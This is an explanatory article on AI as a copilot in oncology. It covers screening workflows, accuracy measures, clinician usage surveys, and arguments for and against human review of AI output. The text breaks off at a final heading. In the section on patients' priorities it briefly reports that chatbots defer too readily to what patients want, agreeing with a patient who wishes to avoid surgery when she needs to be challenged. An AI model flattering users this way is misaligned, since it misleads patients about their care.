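# AI as a copilot in cancer care and research: the case for keeping clinicians and researchers in the loop

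## How AI assistants are used in cancer care and research

Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) software for cancer care and research on large numbers of earlier images, reports or laboratory results. For a new case, the software produces a score, an outline, a draft or a suggestion. Radiologists use it on mammograms, pathologists on biopsy slides, oncologists to search the medical literature, and laboratory scientists to sift data and plan experiments. A trained person usually reviews the output and decides what to do next. Clinicians, developers and researchers disagree about how much this review achieves and which tasks could be done without it.

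A copilot is an AI system that informs, drafts or proposes while a named human makes the decision and is responsible for the result. The word is also a sales term. OpenEvidence, a US company whose software answers clinicians' questions from medical journals, markets its product as an "AI copilot", according to the journal ONCOLOGY (2026). A human is in the loop when a person reviews every AI output before it takes effect. Use is autonomous when an output takes effect without a person reviewing that case.

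The terms "human in the loop" and "autonomous use" describe how people use the software, and the same program can be used either way. Suppose it gives a mammogram a very low cancer score. If a radiologist looks at the images before the clinic sends out a normal result, a human is in the loop. If the clinic sends the result based on the score alone, the use is autonomous. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* compared two such options: an "AI-companion" that replaces one of two radiologists, and an "AI-standalone" system that makes the initial reading with no radiologist.

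### The software

Most AI in cancer clinics so far does one narrow job on one kind of data. Examples in *Artificial intelligence in oncology* include GI Genius, which points out possible precancerous growths during a colonoscopy, and DERM, which sorts suspicious skin lesions. Such programs put an image, or part of one, into a category such as "cancer" or "no cancer".

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns in training to predict the next word in a text, and it answers a question by producing one likely word after another. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* (Truhn and Kather, 2026) gives the example of a note about an untreated prostate cancer that breaks off just before the level of PSA, a blood marker. The model learns that "elevated" is a more likely continuation than "low". The same mechanism also produces hallucinations, which are fluent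 but false statements. A model that lacks the relevant fact still produces a plausible sentence, and readers can't tell from its grammar or tone that it is a guess. Truhn and Kather add that most training methods do not reward a model for declining to answer.

Retrieval-augmented generation is a partial remedy. The software searches a chosen collection, such as treatment guidelines or journal articles, and the LLM then writes its answer from the retrieved passages, so a reader can check the answer against its sources. The model can still attribute a sentence to the wrong source, go beyond what a passage supports or confuse two similar drug names. The search can also go wrong. At a conference covered in *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026), Samyukta Mullangi, a vice president of OpenEvidence, said her company's product fails mainly when a poorly framed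 question retrieves the wrong sources.

An AI agent is a system, usually built around an LLM, that carries out several steps and uses tools by itself. In *AI Agents for Multimodal Oncology Diagnosis*, Yang, Shan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from ordinary automation, which follows a fixed sequence, by their use of feedback. An agent keeps track of the task, picks a tool and revises its plan based on the result. In oncology, the tools might be a program that predicts a mutation from a biopsy slide, a calculator that adjusts a dose to kidney function, and a literature search. *Precision oncology*, a review of such systems, calls single agents in cancer care "nascent".

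### One patient's path

In most organised European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is known as double reading. If both find something suspicious, or if they disagree, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator usually settles the matter, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains for Norway. AI software can score the same images and outline suspicious areas. The screening programme of Denmark's Capital Region and some clinics in Hungary and the United States already use it. In *ESR Essentials*, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, recommend that radiologists treat these tools as an optional aid, which they may overrule without explaining why in the report. The radiologists decide whether to recall a woman for further tests.

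When cancer is suspected, a doctor may take a small tissue sample, called a biopsy, and a pathologist examines stained slices of it. Software can mark suspicious areas on a digital slide. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* names two deployed pathology tools, Paige Prostate Detect and Ibex, both as aids for prostate cancer. Other models estimate from the ordinary stain whether a tumour has hormone receptors or carries a particular mutation. Arturo Loaiza-Bonilla, an oncologist who spoke to ONCOLOGY, expects such estimates to arrive before the pathologist's own reading, which would help most where pathologists are scarce. The pathologist still makes the diagnosis, and a laboratory test can check the software's estimate.

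Patients next have scans to see how far the cancer has spread. AI can outline a tumour or an organ, locate an abnormality, or label it as benign or malignant, and a radiologist checks the result. Its usefulness depends on the type of scan. For breast MRI, Schiaffino and colleagues found that commercial tools add little for experienced radiologists and that most newer models remain in research. LLMs can also rewrite scan reports. At the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, used LLMs on the hospital's own computers to shorten 814 CT reports by more than half on average. They did not systematically check whether this changed the reports' meaning. In later versions they put less weight on brevity, because heavy compression can lose clinical detail.

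Her case then goes to a tumour board, a meeting of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and other specialists who agree on a treatment plan. Puneeth Indurlal of the American Oncology Network said at the panel Gallagher covered that the clearest gains from AI so far are in assembling information, since a clinician may face hundreds of pages of hospital notes from scattered files. More ambitious systems propose treatments. *Eye on AI*, from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), describes four linked agents that Tae Hyun Hwang built at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The process ends in a "virtual tumor board", where software "oncologists" assess the case alongside human ones. Clinics do not use the system yet, and Hwang expects it to be formally tested first. Human oncologists would still choose the treatment.

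The board may also want to know whether a clinical trial would suit her. Trials state their entry criteria in free text, which an LLM can turn into searchable rules. It can then compare those rules with her record and list possible matches, with a reason for each. Trial staff then have to confirm that she qualifies, and she decides whether to take part.

Finally, her oncologist prescribes treatment. Software can calculate a dose, grade side effects or draft the visit note from a recording. Johnetta Blakely of Tennessee Oncology told the same panel that she used to take charts home every day and now does so about once a quarter. She would never let an AI agent place orders for her, because she holds herself responsible for any order in her name.

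### Research tasks

Cancer researchers hand over similar work to AI. An LLM can search for and summarise papers, and the researcher then checks that the papers exist and support the claims attributed to them. It can also suggest hypotheses, for example that a drug approved for one disease blocks a protein a tumour depends on. An agent can analyse gene measurements or patient records by writing and running code. It can also help plan experiments by proposing which compounds to test, in which cells and against which controls.

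Reviewers differ on how much AI can contribute to research. *AI and Big Data in Oncology* presents ChatGPT as particularly useful for literature reviews, hypotheses and study frameworks. *Shaping the Future of Men's Health* says that research agents struggle to produce novel hypotheses and mostly improve existing techniques by finding better settings. In either case, scientists choose which ideas to pursue and are responsible for what they publish. A laboratory experiment can refute a bad idea with a loss of time and materials, whereas a bad treatment suggestion that the oncologist fails to catch reaches a patient.

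### Who looks first

An AI program's effect depends a good deal on when the human sees its output and what happens when the human disagrees with it. These arrangements are most fully worked out in breast screening, and *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) sorts 13 studies by arrangement.

In one arrangement, the AI works first and a human reviews its output. In screening, the radiologist reads the mammogram with the software's marks and scores already available. Similarly, a doctor can start a visit note from the software's draft. This can save time and direct attention, but the human may never form a view without the software. They may accept a suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong (automation bias) or discount one that is right (automation neglect). Over time, relying on the tool can also erode a person's own ability (deskilling).

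When AI provides a second opinion, the radiologist records a judgement before seeing the AI's result. In screening, the AI typically replaces the second reader, and another radiologist settles any disagreement. Sossavi and colleagues found this design more often than any other. A simpler version skips the arbitration and recalls every woman flagged by either the radiologist or the AI.

A safety net is an AI alert that prompts a second look at a case only after a human has judged it normal. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tested one on the mammograms of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. After routine double reading, the software flagged 1,345 women whom the radiologists had not recalled. Human reviewers re-examined these cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. The safety net increased reading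 work by about 6 percent and recalls by 11 percent. This type of alert can catch cancers that radiologists missed without cancelling any recall they have already made.

Triage means sorting cases by estimated risk so that they get different amounts of human attention. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, mammograms with the highest of ten risk scores went to two radiologists and all others to one, so every woman had at least one human reader. In other designs, triage becomes autonomous use because the software clears the lowest-risk mammograms without a radiologist looking at them, and in some versions it also recalls the highest-risk women automatically. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the share of mammograms that skipped human reading ranged from 20 to 70 percent. Every test of autonomous triage in their review was retrospective, meaning that the researchers applied the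 rule to mammograms from women whose care did not depend on it.

### How to measure a screening programme

An invented example shows how the usual measures fit together. Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have breast cancer. (Sossavi and colleagues take about 50 in 10,000 as typical of European programmes that screen every two years.) The radiologists recall 300 women, of whom 48 have cancer. The other 12 cancers are diagnosed before the next screening is due.

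| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women with cancer | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Women without cancer | 252 | 9,688 | 9,940 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

- The recall rate is 300 out of 10,000, or 3 percent.
- The cancer detection rate, the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 women screened, is 4.8.
- The 12 missed cases are interval cancers: cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Their rate is 1.2 per 1,000.
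- Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the test flags, is 48 out of 60, or 80 percent.
- Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the test clears, is 9,688 out of 9,940, or about 97.5 percent.

There is a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. If the radiologists became more cautious and recalled 600 women, they might find 52 of the cancers. Sensitivity would rise to about 87 percent, but 548 healthy women would have further tests instead of 252, and specificity would fall to about 94.5 percent. The same trade-off applies to an AI system's threshold, the score above which it flags a case.

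A screening programme can calculate its detection rate soon after screening, but it can't calculate sensitivity until interval cancers have had time to appear. De Vries and colleagues could not yet give the true sensitivity of their readers or their software because the three-year follow-up was still running.

### How many clinicians use AI

Surveys from 2026 suggest that most US physicians now use AI at work. The American Medical Association (AMA) gave a figure of 81 percent in a press release, *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), but in the full results, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), that figure covers "any awareness or use". In the survey, 72 percent of physicians had at least one AI application in their practice, and another 9 percent were unsure what their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing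 research and standards of care, at 39 percent, while 17 percent used AI to assist diagnosis.

Doximity, an online network for US health professionals, found that 57 percent of oncologists used AI. It surveyed 3,151 of its own physician members between November 2025 and January 2026, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. Doximity's figure for all physicians in January was 63 percent, but the highest rate for any specialty was only 64 percent, so the specialty figures probably pool the whole survey period. The difference therefore does not show that oncologists lag behind. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported that by November 2026 more than half of physicians in a new Doximity survey said they used AI daily. Use looks lower worldwide. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries and found that 49 percent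 used AI for work and only 37 percent called AI tools trustworthy, according to Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*.

The largest numbers come from OpenEvidence. Mullangi told the oncology panel that nearly 65 percent of US physicians use it and that its users send about 2 million queries a day. These are company claims. Researchers from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital have since published a more detailed count in the journal *JAMA*. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reported that OpenEvidence supplied the data and that three of its employees are co-authors, so the count is not fully independent. The researchers counted 556,200 physicians who used the platform between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly active users of all professions, including nurse practitioners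 and physician assistants, rose from 355 to 703,265.

In June 2026 active users sent an average of 39.5 queries each, or a little over 900,000 a day in total. That is less than half the company's later figure. Rapid growth might explain the gap, or the company may count users whom the researchers left out.

Oncologists and haematologists used the platform more than any other specialty. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9 percent of queries across all clinicians were about clinical decisions, so a large part of this use directly concerns patients' care.

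In a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 US clinicians, 89 percent had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20 percent had received any formal training in it, according to HealthDay's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026). In a companion survey of 5,330 US adults, 56 percent said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions in their own care if their doctor could override them, and 9 percent said they would want AI to decide without a doctor's review.

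## The case for keeping clinicians and researchers in charge

Several large medical organisations also insist that doctors should make the final decisions. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool rather than an autonomous decision-maker and call for physician oversight of all its uses in patient care. In August it published a framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), under which doctors would not necessarily keep every task they do today but would remain responsible for weighing the evidence and competing risks and for fitting the decision to the patient. The American College of Physicians wants AI to have only "a supportive role in clinical decision-making", according to an essay on the investment firm Khosla Ventures' website that criticises this position. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance asks that humans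 always keep final control over medical decisions, according to *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*.

The two main societies of cancer doctors are less absolute. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) published six principles in 2024 and updated them in 2025. The ASCO Post's *ASCO and AI in Oncology* lists them as transparency, informed stakeholders, fairness, accountability, oversight and privacy, and human-centred application. Under the last, AI should not replace sensitive conversations that need a human. ASCO (2024) described this principle in a slide presentation as "human in the loop", but its wording is about contact with patients and does not require a person to review every output. ASCO does want insurers to require human review in prior authorisation, the process by which a US insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment.

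The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) convened 20 experts, who reviewed the literature and reached agreement through structured rounds of voting (a Delphi process). Their *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025) covers tools for patients, tools for professionals and systems that run in the background of a hospital. It recommends that patients' tools be used within supervised care. It says the other two kinds need systematic validation and continuous monitoring, which is less strict than reviewing each case. In The Cancer Letter's article *ESMO publishes guidances on AI tools for clinicians, patients, and researchers*, one ESMO author said such tools "can go completely rogue and nobody notices" without some human oversight.

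All these documents are expert opinion, not tests of whether oversight works, and most come from organisations whose members' jobs are at stake.

### Two proposals for dividing the work

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Prescribe Cancer Drugs and Perform Other Tasks*, the haematologists Chen and Gale dislike the phrase "physician in the loop" because to them it suggests a process built around the AI, with a doctor added. They would rather start from care that people run and ask where AI fits into it. In their model, an oncologist would delegate work to the AI as a senior doctor does to a junior one, deciding which tasks to withhold, which tasks the AI does better, and how it should report back.

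They would not have the AI tell patients which treatment the doctor has chosen, because most patients would rather have that conversation with their oncologist. They also advise against letting the AI message patients and pharmacies about prescriptions, since its messages might contradict the oncologist's. They would give the AI tasks such as checking that a drug is in stock, searching a patient's record for signs that a drug may harm them, and comparing the outcomes of similar patients on different treatments. The AI would also propose the prescription. The oncologist would accept, change or reject it, and the AI would then enter the confirmed order.

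The split would vary by disease. In childhood acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, carrying out the treatment protocol is much harder than choosing it, so Chen and Gale expect AI to help mainly with placing the many drug and test orders the protocol requires. They concede that delegating to an AI raises the problem of how to monitor and correct it. Their essay is a proposal, and they offer no data on how often an oncologist would notice a bad prescription.

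In *Beyond autonomy*, Bagci (2026) argues that medicine needs AI "teammates" rather than AI doctors. One of his examples is a Microsoft system that gathers scans, pathology and clinical data for tumour boards, which cuts preparation from hours to minutes and leaves the discussion to the specialists. He accepts autonomous AI for high-volume, low-risk sorting, such as reporting normal chest X-rays, but not for complex diagnoses or treatment decisions.

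Some of Bagci's evidence is weaker than he suggests. He emphasizes a Stanford study in which a team of AI agents, each the best at its own subtask, reached the right diagnosis in 67.7 percent of cases, while a team of individually weaker but better-integrated agents did so in 77.4 percent. Both teams consisted entirely of software, so the result helps show how to connect agents but not whether a human should make the decision.

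Behind these positions are five separate arguments, and they would not all fare equally well if AI became more accurate than doctors.

### What the record leaves out

An oncologist may know that a patient was out of breath after walking in from the car park, that he wants to be well for a wedding in June, and that his wife answers whenever someone asks him about pain. If little of this is in his file, software that works from the file will recommend treatment suited to a fitter or more willing patient.

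Missing data in a health record can lead an LLM to supply incorrect clinical details, said Miriam Koopman, a co-author of the ESMO guidance, in ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology*. At the oncology panel Gallagher covered, Puneeth Indurlal said that an AI agent that finds no result for a biomarker should report the gap and ask, not treat the result as negative. Patients who consult chatbots directly can also introduce errors. One man with prostate cancer alarmed himself by mistyping his PSA level, his oncologist told Katie Couric Media for *What AI Gets Wrong About Cancer*.

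This argument holds only if clinicians know relevant things that the software doesn't and make better decisions by using them. The first condition is becoming less certain. Johnetta Blakely of Tennessee Oncology told the panel that the software that drafts her notes from recordings of visits often captures details she would have left out. Once the conversation is in the record, another program can use it. Software can also gather information by asking questions. Bagci reports that AMIE, a Google system, surpassed primary care doctors on 30 of 32 criteria for diagnostic conversations, although the conversations took place by text, with unlimited time and no real patients.

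The argument would fail if researchers gave an AI system the full record, including the conversations, and found that patients did no better when their oncologists did not follow its advice. As it stands, the argument supports review only by someone who knows the patient. It gives little support for human review in breast screening, where radiologists have usually never met the women whose images they judge.

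### Different mistakes

People and software also have different weaknesses. Bagci credits AI with recall of thousands of guidelines and steady attention to routine work, and humans with judgement in unprecedented cases. If people and AI make mistakes in different cases, each can catch some of the other's.

How much a second reader helps depends on how often both readers miss the same cancers. Suppose a radiologist and a program each miss 10 cancers in 100. If their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only about one. If they miss the same ten, the second reader catches no additional cancers. The Aberdeen safety net found cancers after double reading, which shows that the overlap is not complete.

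ESMO's *Artificial intelligence can assist multidisciplinary tumour boards make faster and data-informed decisions* reports two studies in which professionals made fewer errors and agreed more often when they had AI support. The case for keeping doctors in charge also requires that they improve on the AI's performance, which becomes harder as the software gets better.

Suppose an AI system gives the wrong advice in 10 cases out of 100. The doctor who reviews it corrects half of the wrong answers but also overrules 5 percent of the right ones. She removes five errors and adds four or five, so the doctor and the software together do very slightly better than the software alone. A later version is wrong in only 2 cases out of 100, and she corrects and overrules answers at the same rates. She now removes one error and adds about five, so her review does more harm than good.

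Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla make this objection in the August 2026 *JAMA* essay posted on Khosla Ventures' website. Medical Economics reported their argument that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together, and people who step in to correct it will probably make its results worse. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that doctors are likely to make more mistakes when they overrule AI. Neal Khosla, who runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla, who founded Khosla Ventures, have a commercial interest, as TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* notes.

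These arguments have some support from a source with less at stake. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, accepts that AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, but adds that such tests don't capture the breadth or depth of clinical practice. However, human review removes few of an AI's errors when reviewers defer to it, and Bagci himself cites a study in which experts who disagreed with an AI gave way even when their first judgement was right.

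This argument may not hold if AI is more accurate than doctors. Comparing doctors alone, AI alone and the two together on real patients would settle the question for a given task. If AI alone did best, the argument would fail for that task but could still hold for others.

### Irreversible treatment

A surgeon can't restore a pancreas after removing it, and chemotherapy can permanently damage nerves or hearing. Because such harm can't be undone, it is better to catch mistakes before treatment than to try to correct them later. Indurlal also considered whether errors could be fixed when he told the panel that AI could handle some operational tasks alone. If AI creates a duplicate chart from a fax, for example, staff can correct it.

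For other tasks, it is less clear how much autonomy AI should have. Samyukta Mullangi of OpenEvidence suggested allowing some where the value is high and the risk low, such as making daily check-ins with patients that clinics lack the staff to make, or adjusting doses by a fixed protocol. Indurlal pointed out that an agent sorting patients' symptom reports could fail to pass on a serious one. Even routine check-ins carry this risk, because a patient on chemotherapy may report a fever.

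Some evidence suggests that LLMs are weakest where mistakes are hardest to reverse. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* tested models on summaries of past cases of liver, pancreatic and bile-duct cancer. Their advice varied when the researchers repeated the same query, and it was least accurate for surgical decisions. The researchers conclude that the treating team would have to review every recommendation, but they did not measure patient outcomes or whether such a review catches the errors. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a systematic review, compares LLMs to "medical interns" who can draft a plan under strict senior supervision. It proposes matching oversight to risk, with ordinary quality checks for case summaries and guideline searches.

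Whether reviewing an AI's output is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong, how serious its errors are, how often the reviewer catches them, and how long each review takes. Suppose an AI proposes a seriously wrong treatment once in 1,000 cases, the oncologist catches half of these errors, and each review takes two minutes. Preventing one serious error then takes 2,000 reviews on average, or about 67 hours of an oncologist's time. That seems worthwhile to prevent a needless operation, but not to prevent a duplicate chart.

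The weak point of this argument is the share of errors that reviewers catch, which has to be measured. If oncologists caught almost none of them, the 67 hours would achieve nothing. Waiting for a specialist to sign off may also do irreversible harm if the cancer grows in the meantime. As AI improves, the argument gradually weakens because preventing each error takes more reviews. Strictly, the argument calls only for some kind of check, and for a predicted mutation, a laboratory test may be better than a person's second opinion.

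Clinical trials already provide a check in cancer research at the point where errors become dangerous. In The ASCO Post's *Four Ways AI Is Transforming Patient Care*, Ethan Cerami of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute says that a drug designed by AI will face the same trials as any other. Errors before that stage are far less serious, so this argument gives researchers less reason to review every step an AI takes.

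### Someone to answer to the patient

A patient who suffers from a treatment can ask her oncologist why he chose it. He can explain himself, apologise, change the treatment and, in a serious case, lose his licence. Software can produce an explanation, but it holds no licence and has no duty to her. On this view, she is owed a person who answers for the decision, even if the decision was a good one.

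*Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI* (Gallagher and Blakely, 2026) describes Blakely's refusal to let an AI agent place her orders. Her rule is that for anything high-stakes that reaches the patient, the physician must review the order and click the button. She is stricter than Chen and Gale, who would let the AI enter an order once the oncologist had confirmed the treatment. The difference matters if the software enters an order slightly different from the one the oncologist approved.

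Younger doctors seem to share the principle. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants agreed that they could not transfer medical responsibility to an LLM and that "The LLM said so" would not justify a decision. They also felt some relief when an LLM supported them, though several thought this relief could be misleading because their responsibility had not changed. One participant could imagine sharing responsibility if a manufacturer vouched for 99 percent accuracy and accepted the legal consequences. Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University, told The ASCO Post that clinicians now bear the liability but that developers, and perhaps health systems, should share it. ASCO's principles already ask developers to take responsibility for their systems. Legal liability is only part of a clinician's responsibility,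 though, because paying damages does not explain a decision to the patient.

The main premise is moral and holds that someone must answer for a bad outcome. Greater accuracy would make bad outcomes rarer, but someone would still have to answer for them. The case also rests on an empirical premise, that the responsible clinician can judge what she signs. Indurlal said that a practice should not adopt a tool if it can't trace how the tool reached a recommendation. If clinicians turned out to approve most AI output unread, the moral premise would still hold, but they would be answering for decisions they had not really made.

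The argument also doesn't justify everything Blakely asks for. A consultant answers for her junior doctors' work without repeating all of it, and a scientist answers for a paper without running every analysis herself. Accountability requires a named person to choose the tool, set its limits and respond when it fails, but it does not by itself require that person to review every case.

### Longer life or fewer side effects

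One treatment might offer a patient about 14 months of life, with weekly hospital visits and constant nausea, while another might offer about 11 months, mostly at home. Even if an AI system predicted both outcomes perfectly, it could not determine from the data which is better, because that depends on what she wants from the time she has.

Chen and Gale note that patients may care more about quality of life, time out of hospital or cost than about survival or the time before their cancer grows. Yet most expert consensus statements and guidelines judge treatments by the last two. Software that ranks treatments by guideline therefore favours longer life before anyone has asked what the patient wants. They conclude that oncologists need more help from AI in weighing conflicting goals, but that people should make the final decision.

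A doctor's approval at the end may not undo the effect of how an LLM has already framed a choice. *Accountability for large language models in health care* applies this to consent, arguing that when an LLM arranges the information for a patient, the order and emphasis affect which options seem relevant, and the confident tone makes this hard to notice. Chatbots can also defer too readily to what a patient already wants. The two oncologists who spoke to Katie Couric Media warn that a patient who mentions wanting to avoid surgery is likely to get agreement when she needs to be challenged.

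The case for human judgement on ethical questions holds even if AI becomes more accurate, because those questions have no correct answer. At a 2026 forum covered in AACR's *AI Empowers Patients to Navigate Cancer Care*, the moderator asked three cancer researchers and a patient advocate whether human medical judgement would become irrelevant if AI got better than oncologists at predicting, detecting and curing cancer. All four said no. George Sledge, a breast oncologist, said that questions of practical ethics come up 10 to 20 times a day in a doctor's office.

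But the argument gives authority to the patient first, and to the doctor only as someone who helps her work out what she wants. Studies can test whether doctors do this well. If one found that doctors often misjudged their patients' priorities, and that software did better by asking patients directly, that would weaken the case for the doctor's role in the decision without weakening the case for the patient's. Researchers face a similar choice about which questions deserve money and patients' time, and a more accurate model does not settle that either.

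### What patients want

Patients' views matter most to the last two arguments, which are about what doctors owe them. The most direct evidence comes from the West Health-Gallup survey, though it covered adults in general. Far more US adults accepted AI decisions that a doctor could override than wanted AI decisions without a doctor's review. In a survey of cancer survivors cited by The ASCO Post, 44 percent said they were scared of AI in oncology. Hugo Campos, who writes about patients' use of AI, told the magazine he would have expected a higher share. The same article reports that about a third of cancer patients consult chatbots about their results or symptoms.

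Clinicians describe patients as more relaxed. Koopman says they are generally open to LLMs in their care. Blakely asks permission before she records a visit for her note-taking software, and only one patient has declined. She adds that her patients are used to decisions that draw on opinions from colleagues and tumour boards, and that many have consulted AI before they arrive. These are impressions from people who use the tools, and agreeing to note-taking software is very different from agreeing to let a machine choose chemotherapy.

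Some patients want AI as an extra check on their doctors. Saranne Rothberg, the patient advocate at the AACR forum, who has had stage 4 breast cancer, asked her care team whether AI had assessed her scans in addition to the radiologist. Her request fits a copilot arrangement, but she made it because she wanted more scrutiny, not because she distrusted the software. None of these surveys or anecdotes shows what patients would choose if AI alone were more accurate than their doctor, which is the situation Emanuel and his co-authors expect.

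## The case for letting AI handle some tasks alone

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argued in *Radiology* in July 2025 that radiologists reading scans with an AI program lose much of the benefit of its accuracy because they trust its advice too much (automation bias) or too little (automation neglect). Radiologists are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it", Rajpurkar said in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025).

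Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical example of a program that detects 95 percent of lung nodules on chest CTs, while radiologists detect 90 percent. Suppose there are 100 nodules, and a radiologist reviewing the program's marks adds three of the five it missed but rejects eight of the 95 it found. The total is then 90, the same as if she had worked alone. She would accept more of the program's mistakes if she trusted it more and reject more of its correct marks if she trusted it less, so she would need to know which marks are wrong. Rajpurkar and Topol therefore propose "role separation", in which radiologists and AI do different tasks or handle different cases instead of doing the same work together.

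Langlotz draws the opposite conclusion from his example. He would keep both the radiologist and the program, since a radiologist will find some of the nodules the program misses. *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025) reports his view that when AI alone beats AI plus experts, the experts need better training in how to use it. The evidence partly supports each side. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians without it. But fewer than half of the human-AI teams did better than both clinicians alone and AI alone.

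This is a good reason to doubt shared review, but it does not show that separate duties would work better. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to find out, and they reject complete automation. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest because he co-founded a2z Radiology AI, which develops software that checks a single scan for many conditions. He told Orenstein that the evidence of over-trust and under-trust comes from narrower tools and that broader systems might work better alongside radiologists.

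### Three ways to divide the work

In the AI-first model, software prepares the case and a radiologist interprets it. Before a follow-up CT for bowel cancer, for example, the software could collect the patient's earlier scans, operation notes and treatment dates. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol think such software must get much better at handling context before hospitals can use it widely. Radiologists could also still trust the software too much. If its summary leaves out an old melanoma, the radiologist may misjudge a new spot on the liver.

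In the doctor-first model, the radiologist reads the images and AI does the work that follows. She might describe a lung nodule, and the software would turn her description into a short conclusion with a recommended date for the next scan. Software can also check her finished report. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* evaluated a program that compares an X-ray with the radiologist's text and prompts a further review if it finds something the text doesn't mention, such as a nodule or mass.

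A radiologist still interprets every image in both of these models. Rajpurkar and Topol favour case allocation, in which AI alone handles some cases, radiologists alone handle others, and the two share the rest. In breast screening, AI could clear the least suspicious mammograms without a human reading them, as the AITIC trial in Spain tested. A hospital could also combine the models. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* repeats Rajpurkar's example of a trauma centre where AI reviews chest X-rays first at night, but the doctor goes first when teaching trainees.

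Case allocation has a weakness that the other models don't. The program that decides whether a case is easy is often the one that reads it, so it may classify a cancer it can't detect as an easy case. Someone also has to choose the score below which no human reviews a case, and data can't determine how many missed cancers are acceptable for a given reduction in work.

Langlotz accepts AI without human oversight in some screening settings, when the images are almost certainly normal. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who also spoke to Orenstein, says the setting matters because a negative result is more reliable where disease is rare.

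| | Disease in 1% of people | Disease in 20% of people |
|---|---:|---:|
| People tested | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| People the program clears | 3,965 | 3,300 |
| Cleared people who have the disease | 5 | 100 |
| Chance that a cleared person is ill | 1 in 793 | 1 in 33 |

A hospital that moved this program from healthy volunteers to sick inpatients would make its "normal" results far less safe, even though the software had not changed. The high reliability in the first column is less impressive than it looks, because a program that cleared all 10,000 people would be right 99 percent of the time. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* advises against using a negative AI result alone to rule out important findings, partly for this reason and partly because AI is less sensitive to subtle abnormalities.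 Of its 21 studies, 18 were retrospective and none measured whether patients did better.

### Where specialists are scarce

The case for letting AI work alone is stronger where patients would otherwise get a late reading or none. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technologies, describes a shortage of dermatologists. Dermatology services in the UK receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60 percent are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6 percent of those urgent cases turn out to be skin cancer. A 2021 report counted 659 consultant dermatologists in England and 159 full-time vacancies, and at least ten NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, had no dermatology consultant. In 2023/24, 120,000 people in England waited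 longer than the standard 28 days to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

The Stanford radiologist Nancy Pham told a conference in 2025 that the volume of scans is growing faster than the world's supply of radiologists, the journalist Cynthia Keen reported. In a hospital without a pathologist, a biopsy may have to wait or be sent to another city. A program that misses slightly more cancers than a specialist could still do less harm if it gives an answer today and the specialist would take three months.

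AI working alone has to be compared with the best alternative a health service could realistically offer. In England, that includes teledermatology, in which dermatologists assess photographs instead of seeing every patient in person. Poorer countries may have no such option, but Gupta warns India against AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. He adds that systems tested elsewhere may not suit Indian patients. Developers may therefore have the least evidence that their software works in the places with the fewest specialists. A faster reading helps only if someone can act on it, since a woman with a suspicious mammogram still needs a biopsy and, if she has cancer, treatment.

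### Value against risk

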